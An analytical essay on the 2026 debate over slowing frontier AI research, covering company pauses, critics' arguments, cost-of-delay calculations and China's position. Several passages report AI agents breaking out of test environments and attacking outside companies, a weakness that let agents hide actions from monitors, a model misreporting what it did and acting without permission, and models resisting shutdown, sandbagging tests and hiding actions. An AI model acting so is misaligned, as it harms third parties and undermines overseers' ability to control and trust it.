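Nobody was hurt in the July incident, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. His argument depends on his worry that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is an informed guess, and he does not show how he arrived at the dates or the amount. The incidents are much better evidence for the narrower claim that models can do harm before release, because the agents attacked outside companies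 while their developer was still testing them.

The incidents may also have been ordinary negligence, a possibility Alberto mentions. In that case, companies might need only better security and could continue to train at full speed. OpenAI has tightened its security: it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But the September escape, two months after the first disclosure, suggests that containment is difficult even for a company that is paying attention. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

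### AI systems that help build their successors

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build even better ones. He says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this. He distinguishes it from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human involvement. He thinks current models cannot do that but may be able to soon. OpenAI agrees that full recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and opposes attempting it until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

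The evidence for a large acceleration is weaker than the warnings about it. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and that Google's Logan Kilpatrick sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. Claude's share of the code doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive, because engineers still have to decide what to build and check the result.

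Limited computing power may also slow the feedback, because research depends on experiments, and a chip takes just as long to run an experiment whether a person or Claude wrote the code. AI could still speed up progress by choosing better experiments or finding more efficient methods, but the 80 percent figure does not measure those abilities, which differ from writing code.

The companies also produce most of these figures themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. A reputation for having AI that builds AI could attract investors as well as alarm them.

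Uncertainty about the speed supports the employees' letter more than it supports an immediate slowdown. Governments need time to build inspection systems and negotiate, and Mowshowitz argues that if they wait until they need these tools, it will be too late. The case for an immediate slowdown depends more on the incidents, which have already happened.

### What happened when companies paused

The companies have tried pacing on a small scale. Between July and November 2026 they stopped or delayed several pieces of work.

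| Company and time | What stopped | What happened next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, after the July incidents | Training of new models | Largely restarted by September, with stronger safeguards | Center for American Progress |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, but OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further | Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* |
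| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Delayed by at least six weeks, to January | Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* |

The pauses show that a laboratory can stop frontier training at short notice, which was not obvious beforehand. They were also short. OpenAI announced a pause in the week before 28 September and was training again by 1 October. It decided for itself when conditions were good enough, and did not announce the restart until 23 October. A government relying on voluntary pauses would have had the same difficulty as the public in judging whether the safeguards justified resuming.

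OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of restricting release while research continues. In OpenAI's tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. Altman called the cancellation a normal business decision, because users would not have liked the model. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

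Anthropic's delay is closer to what Amodei has in mind. He says no incident prompted it, and that Anthropic wants to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has also put new frontier releases on hold until it can detect misuse better, though it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Google kept releasing models, launching four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

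Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. He hopes to spend an extra year or two on alignment, which is longer than the entire lead in most cases. Democratic countries could not stay ahead after slowing that much unless China also slowed or fell further behind, which helps to explain why he combines pacing with stricter controls on chip exports.

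OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argues that common standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. It has not said how large that disadvantage was. Investors, at least, did not seem troubled by Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, Parekh reports.

### Whether the leading companies would write rules for their rivals

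Critics suspect that Amodei wants to slow down everyone else. Hot Air claims that Anthropic would regulate its competitors through auditors who depend on its money or have personal ties to its leaders. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that strict rules would let large laboratories shape the law and shut out newcomers, because they can afford large legal teams. He adds that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off.

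A coordinated slowdown could protect the leading AI companies' position, because if every company slows down by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei promotes coordinated pacing as a way for developers to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

People accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to benefit one's own company. He replies that nobody should rely on technology companies to regulate themselves. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants individual states to be free to go further than a federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. This is a good answer to anyone who fears that Anthropic wants weak rules, but it is less reassuring to a small competitor, who would also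 face the stricter state laws and the lawsuits.

A better reply is that frontier systems already cost so much to build that audits would add little to the expense for anyone able to build one, provided that the legal definition excluded smaller developers. Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law with the same scope would burden the leading developer most and give followers time to catch up.

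The evaluators' independence is harder to judge. METR and Redwood published unflattering findings about OpenAI and did not vouch for its repairs, so they do not approve whatever a company shows them. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, and Hot Air's accusation concerns how such groups would treat Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who supports embedded evaluators, says neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect its trade secrets.

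## The case against restricting research

Some opponents think research is the wrong thing to regulate, even lightly. Others object to a ban or a long halt but could accept disclosure, testing or a short delay. Many in both groups add that a country slowing down alone would lose its lead to China. Two researchers writing in The Wire China disagree, arguing that China is not racing to build human-level AI and that American companies use the idea of a race to resist regulation. Apart from the concern about China, most of the objections would apply even if all countries slowed down.

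### Regulating use instead of research

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for regulating the use of AI. Their term "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity, to which Narayanan compares AI in a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He expects AI's effects to take decades because so much else has to change before organisations can use it well.

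Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a model usually lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. A criminal planning a phishing attack might use one to research a company's employees and then write them convincing emails. Each task is harmless on its own, and a marketer might also ask for a persuasive email. If the developer makes the model refuse, marketers lose a useful tool. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly guard against biological weapons by putting checks where people buy dangerous materials.

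Narayanan and Kapoor extend this reasoning to AI that acts against its operators. In their view, organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly robbed the shop, its owners would switch it off long before they put it in charge of a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

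The attacks of July 2026 are hard to reconcile with regulating only the use of AI. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, before anyone had trusted them with important work, so a rule on use would not have applied. According to a commentary from the University of Sydney, the attacks reflected a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI, not an emerging superintelligence. That explanation fits the view that AI is a normal technology, but it still implies some regulation of research because the failure happened inside the developer, just as governments regulate safety in chemical plants as well as the sale of chemicals.

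The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the slow timetable. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself and become capable enough to make present judgements about its limits irrelevant. If so, rules that apply only once organisations adopt AI would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay list, *At a glance*, includes an August 2026 piece on two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. This gives their view some support, but two cases are too few to establish what agents will do in 2030.

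In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that a measure needs stronger justification if it addresses harms that have not happened, burdens people who would not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Rules on a laboratory's internal security now avoid the first two problems fairly easily, because the harm has happened and the developers' own systems caused it. A ban on superintelligence would still address a harm that has not happened.

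The argument for regulating use therefore counts against licences, caps and bans on research, but not against every duty on developers. Its proponents support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they think would help whether or not they are right about AI.

### Doubts that current methods lead to superintelligence

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In a Paris lecture, he answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). If he is right, restricting these models would hold back a useful technology without helping to prevent superintelligence.

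In his best-known argument, LeCun compares a model with a small child, using figures that appear in Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 2 megabytes of visual data a second, or a little over 100 terabytes in total. LeCun concludes that children learn how the physical world works by watching and handling things, and that more text will not teach a model the same thing. His company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models" that predict how their surroundings will change.

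The comparison measures the volume of data, not how much anyone can learn from it. Much of what the eye sees is repetitive, and children born blind also grow up intelligent. In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun makes the related claim that language models retrieve knowledge but do not invent solutions. That claim looks weaker than it did. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* notes that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics. Even if some of the proofs fail, the work is hard to describe as retrieval. LeCun made an exception for mathematics and software in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. Those are large exceptions, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software.

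People can also share his doubts and still want restrictions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models will not produce general intelligence, but he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport argues that companies will care less about the damage they do on the way if they believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race.

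LeCun's argument is strong against a ban meant only to stop superintelligence, but it is a weak objection to security rules, because agents well short of superintelligence have already broken into companies. He also told his Seoul audience that AI advances gradually and that, with proper safety standards, developing it would be safer than building jets. Aviation regulators must approve a new jet before it carries passengers, so his comparison fits a licensing system well.

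### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, now argues that delaying superintelligence would also lead to deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

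A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off, though its inputs are not forecasts. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, the delay would save that many lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points (6 million divided by 8.2 billion). If AI would prevent every death, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.7 points.

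| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that repays it | Lives lost in a ten-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that repays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 6 million | 0.07 points | 60 million | 0.7 points |
| All | 60 million | 0.7 points | 600 million | 7 points |

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would be a ten-year delay if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

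Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk and on how quickly safety research reduces it. If the risk is 10 percent and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point, which justifies a year's delay even if AI would prevent every death. If the risk is only 1 percent, the same research reduces it by 0.1 percentage points, which justifies the delay on the lower estimate of AI's benefits but not on the higher one. If, as LeCun believes, there is no risk of extinction, no delay is worthwhile.

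Counting lives gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 5. Most people who die in a given year are old, and ordinary medical progress might give each of them, say, another ten years. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Measured in life-years, a delay that costs 6 million people ten years each needs to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.02 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI reversed ageing, however, an 85-year-old would have as much to lose as a child, and the required cut would return to 0.07 points. The case against delay therefore depends heavily on whether AI would reverse ageing or only improve medicine.

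Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would make people young again. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left. Launching it now is then better than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

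Few people propose never building it, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. In his basic model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while some people die before they can benefit. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, m1 is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. He sets m0 at 2.5 percent, or one in 40. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the formula gives about 19 percent. A developer facing a 10 percent risk of killing everyone should therefore launch immediately. At 20 percent it should wait about eight months, and at 50 percent about nine years.

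These waits are too short even on Bostrom's own terms. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent gives the right life expectancy but far too many early deaths. Only about 0.7 percent of people die each year, because young people rarely do. Using that rate in the formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19 percent to about 6 percent, although the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

Bostrom also counts only people alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this ignores the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a very long life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

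Concern for future generations can also weigh against delay, because a long delay would prolong other dangers that a superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pathogens. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it when the risk from AI is comparatively low. For example, if the other dangers carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and AI would eliminate them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to avoid raising the total risk.

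Economic growth involves a similar tradeoff. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth, starting a year late would leave the world economy about 1 percent smaller in every later year. But a delay in frontier research would take time to affect the economy. The Mint article points out that most businesses still use only modest AI capabilities, and they could keep adopting existing models during a halt in frontier training. Narayanan expects AI to take decades to transform society, which also fits poorly with the idea that each year of delay leads to millions of deaths.

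Bostrom does not oppose every delay, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He suggests moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers could learn most from studying the actual system. His argument therefore counts against a long ban or an early halt, and in favour of a short pause late in development. One weakness is that his models place all the danger at launch, whereas in the July attacks OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing.

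### Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause

A pause in training would not necessarily stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding more efficient methods. When the pause ended, developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods, known as an overhang, at once. Bostrom fears that this would make progress more explosive than if AI had advanced steadily, and that society would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

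The jump could be large. MIRI assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year, which would make them 27 times as efficient after a three-year pause. If the supply of AI chips also doubled every year, developers would have eight times as much computing power. Together, these gains would allow a training run equivalent to one 216 times as large as the last one before the pause. Without a pause, developers would have built several generations of models in those three years and could have found problems in the weaker ones.

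These figures are probably too high, because a pause would also slow the accumulation of chips and efficiency gains. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, although they would still need some to run existing models. Many efficiency gains come from experiments, and testing whether a method works at the largest scale requires a large training run. A government could also raise the limit in stages, so that developers would have to build and test intermediate models.

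However, a treaty might collapse in a crisis rather than end in an orderly way, and each country would then have a reason to use its chips before its rivals did. MIRI's rules on leaving the agreement and on research into methods and chips would reduce this danger, but they are among the most intrusive parts of its plan.

The objection is therefore serious for a long cap on training that doesn't restrict chips or methods, but it hardly affects a short pause. If methods improve threefold a year, they would improve by a factor of about 1.3 during the 90-day wait that Amodei proposes. Bostrom raises a different problem with short pauses. If one came too early and achieved nothing visible, people could become less willing to pause when it mattered.

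### Concentration of power

Whoever enforces restrictions on research gains power over science and industry. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that power to grow as training becomes cheaper, because a government trying to keep advanced AI scarce would have to move from licensing a few companies to restricting open-weight models, and then perhaps to controlling what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

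One example cited against restricting research is the American campaign against encryption in the 1990s. The government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages, so it controlled exports, proposed compulsory backdoors and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and the executive branch eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can misjudge a new technology, but also that a democracy can remove bad controls.

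Bostrom worries more about controls that nobody could remove. If a ban exempted national security, the most advanced work would move to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk that a small group would use AI to seize power. A worldwide ban without exemptions would need a worldwide enforcer, which could itself become oppressive.

Restrictions might also strengthen the largest companies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if everyone depends on a few models, one flaw can affect all their users, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the largest companies could study the strongest systems closely. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* adds that industry self-regulation could produce a cartel.

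Leaving research unrestricted would also leave power concentrated. The cost of training already limits the frontier to a handful of companies, and one that built a far more capable system than its rivals would gain enormous power without help from the law. Governments can also act arbitrarily without a research law, as ARI's complaint about unexplained blocks on releases suggests. A statute with published criteria, time limits and a right of appeal could give officials less discretion than they have now.

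The danger of concentrating power depends on the kind of restriction. A licence that officials can refuse for any reason gives them the most power. A fixed compute limit leaves less to their judgement, but someone still has to inspect the data centres. Disclosure and testing rules add little to the danger. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that laws such as California's SB 53 add about 1 percent to the cost of training, which would not stop a company that could afford to train a frontier model.

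### Open-weight developers and defenders

Strict limits on training would also affect people who never train a frontier model. Universities, small companies and public bodies use open-weight models because they can run them cheaply and adapt them. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more compute than MIRI's proposed limit allows, so nobody could legally train a successor at the same scale under that limit. Licences could cause similar problems if they required developers to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, because the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

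Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would also hurt people who defend computer systems. For years, defenders have used automatic tools to find software flaws on a scale no human could match. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Attackers can download the same tools, but defenders have better access to their own systems and can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools. If governments held such models back, hospitals and schools would lose protection, while a determined state could train its own models.

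*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite premise. It argues that because AI is unusually dangerous, Western countries must not slow work on their defences while their adversaries improve their attacks.

However, defenders have to repair every system, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired system. A small hospital with no security staff may remain vulnerable long after a software company has fixed the flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the first internet worms gave attackers a large temporary advantage. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run, but think it can gain only a few months because open-weight models are so close behind.

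A few months could still be useful if defenders had the new model first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they can find and fix flaws. This approach restricts release but requires research to continue. Defenders' needs are therefore a good argument against banning frontier training, but a weak one against testing a model or releasing it in stages.

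Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that open-weight models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend promoting such models cautiously for now and being ready to change course. A government that changed course could restrict only models not yet released.

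## The Chinese government's position and the debate inside China

The Chinese government, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks governments can manage AI with regulation and technical standards. But Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, while Chinese officials have since 2024 listed loss of control as a risk to prepare for. These officials usually say that development and *anquan*, which means both safety and security, deserve equal weight.

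The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and English translations use either word. The committee behind China's main document on AI risk calls it a "safety" framework in English, but China Daily (2024) introduced the first version as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". An official who promises *anquan* could mean that a model will obey its operators or that foreign hackers won't be able to attack the country.

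### From hypothetical risks to reported incidents

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best record of how official thinking has changed. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a version every September since 2024. The framework is non-binding guidance that classifies risks and recommends responses.

In version 1.0, TC260 treated loss of control as a possibility for future AI. According to Reuters, the committee could not rule out that a system might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

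Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Leading companies helped draft it (Lin 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). It had finer risk classes and new principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The loss-of-control scenario now began with a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which the system would gather resources and seek power. TC260 also adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a governance principle. According to an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website, reported by Reuters, this principle was meant to protect against threats to human survival.

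President Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", Reuters reports. He also told the authorities to watch both the risks within the technology and those that follow from it.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, the opening day of China's cybersecurity week, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It asks whether the technology may exceed "human anticipation and control", as translated in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, and calls for vigilance. Two days earlier, Amodei had cited the same process as a reason for slowing down.

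Version 3.0 also has a box on reported model behavior. Some models ignored an order to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid their actions. Models trying to raise a test score broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did in July.

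The committee took these cases from industry reports, and none of them shows a model seeking power for its own sake. But they do change the official argument, because TC260 was speculating about future systems in 2024 and could point to failures in existing ones two years later. According to Reuters, a Chinese model failed too, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

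### Innovation as the first priority

These warnings have not led Beijing to endorse a slowdown. In its statement of principles, TC260 gives development and safety equal weight, then in the same sentence makes innovation the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*) and risk prevention the starting point and the goal. Officials can cite that sentence to support either innovation or risk prevention.

The first principle has the same ambiguity. It calls for tolerance towards AI research as well as applications, and for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can try new technology and make mistakes. It also calls for prompt action against risks to national security or human survival. A government could cite this passage to justify either stopping a dangerous training run or leaving the researchers alone.

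TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to deal with loss of control. All of these can operate without slowing frontier training. The committee also wants to study internationally agreed norms for catastrophic AI risks. It favours open platforms for that kind of cooperation, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

The part about agents is more concrete. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews compares it to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when it is retired. The commentary contrasts this with the American debate, which focuses on how powerful a model is. In China the usual concern is what the system does. Rules based on behaviour do not lead naturally to a compute cap, because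 a large training run is not in itself bad behaviour.

TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. This fits the wider meaning of *anquan*, which covers more than stopping AI from harming people. OhmyNews adds that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. China and the United States could therefore agree that AI safety matters and still disagree about whether American chip controls help or harm it.

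TC260 is less partisan about open-weight models, which Chinese companies have promoted more than their leading American rivals have. It complains that outsiders can't properly audit the safeguards in closed models. But it concedes that users can remove the safeguards from open ones, and the developer can't then repair every copy.

### The answer to American calls for a slowdown

In his first essay on pacing, published on Saturday, 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also called for a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). By Monday, Chinese state newspapers and the foreign affairs and commerce ministries had responded.

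In an editorial, *China Daily*, a state-owned English-language newspaper, called Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk's support for a slowdown a "coordinated play". It accused them of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The editorial argued that curbs on chips had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so the Americans were moving on to software. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it added. But it also welcomed the planned talks with Washington and said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

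The *Global Times*, a more combative state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the account given in Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI*, Amodei would first choke off China to widen the gap and only then negotiate a slowdown. The newspaper lists three hostile measures:

- a ban on selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another
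- stronger security at AI companies to prevent the theft of model weights

The *Global Times* is right that Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, although he says his steps need not happen in strict order. Its third example is weak, since better security would also keep the weights away from criminals and terrorists. The newspaper also describes runaway technology as a challenge for all humanity, and claims that excluding China would make loss of control more likely.

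Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used similar language on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) takes this as evidence that Xi had rejected a slowdown. The evidence is weak, because Guo was condemning the tone of the American debate and did not say what China would do if everyone slowed down.

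Guo was milder the next day, calling for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent [AI] from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He said no country or company could find a solution alone, and the United Nations should play the main role. At least in public, Beijing's objections are about who would set the rules and whom they would restrict.

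Other parts of the government worry about American models in particular. Reuters reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Chen called for stronger AI security in China, although the same fear could be a reason to want American research slowed.

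### Why a freeze looks like permanent second place

The *Global Times* also quoted Chinese analysts on American motives. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), they argue that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who oppose one share the goal of staying ahead of China. They have some evidence. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had just rejected a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its edge over China, and Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows.

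The effect on China depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind, within Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months.

- If every company had to stop at its present level, China would stay eight months behind for as long as the freeze lasted.
- If both countries continued at half speed, Chinese developers would need 16 months to reach today's American level, and the Americans would have moved on by then.
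- If both countries accepted a single ceiling at today's American level, Chinese developers could catch up in eight months and the gap would close.

The last result assumes that China could still get enough chips, which is what Amodei wants to prevent. The Chinese objection is therefore strong against his plan, which would slow the United States a little while making it harder for China to catch up. It is much weaker against a common ceiling such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, because that would end the American lead.

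The accusation of bad faith is harder to support. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) contends that the American companies called for restraint while accelerating on every front that mattered, from computing power to share offerings. They were spending heavily, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some training that summer, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. A company can want to be safer and to stay ahead of China, and Amodei openly says he wants both.

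Some of the distrust comes from engineers as well as officials. A personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, went viral in September 2026 (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him within six months to a year. He says he keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

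Liu mainly fears that a few companies will keep the most advanced AI for a tiny minority and leave everyone else with feeble systems. He wants cheap, open AI for everyone and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. On this view, an American-led slowdown would be dangerous if it succeeded. A single blog post can't show how common the view is among Chinese developers, but it is evidence against any claim that nobody in China feels part of a race.

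### Chinese experts who take catastrophic risk seriously

Some of China's most senior computer scientists have warned about advanced AI for years. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

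Participants at the London meeting in April 2026 signed a statement about the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could master some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. They also asked countries to work together on prevention, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded. The subject suits diplomacy because both governments fear such attacks and can discuss them without accepting limits on their own research.

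Yao also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its other prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, the State Council. Drawing on dozens of interviews and Chinese documents, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that these experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophe.

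The association has much less power than its membership suggests. It is a network of existing universities and research centres that mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. As of mid-2025 it did not test frontier models, although some members did so separately. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of official support credible, but the exact relationship was unclear. They suspect that the Communist Party backed the association largely because the Party wanted to be included in international discussions.

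The network's name is itself a compromise, with safety before development in the English version and the reverse in the Chinese, which literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues were surprised to find an industry ministry centre with little connection to AI among the members, and suggest it may be there to speak for development.

Reuters quotes Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, as saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to frame and rank them. That is plausible for the people who attend international safety meetings, but they are an unusual group in both countries. People who agree that a risk exists may also still disagree about whether to slow down because of it.

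Some experts quoted in state media also favour cooperation. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), they argue that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's dangers. Western advocates of a treaty make a similar argument, but these experts use it to criticise Washington.

Others dismiss talk of extinction altogether. Corvino and Li (2024), writing in *Survey*, report that some observers regard it as a preoccupation of rich countries, or even as an attempt to hold back technology in poorer ones. The *Global Times* makes a related complaint that safety warnings are cover for commercial interests. Someone can suspect commercial motives and still believe in the risk, so hostility to Amodei is a poor measure of how many Chinese experts think AI is dangerous.

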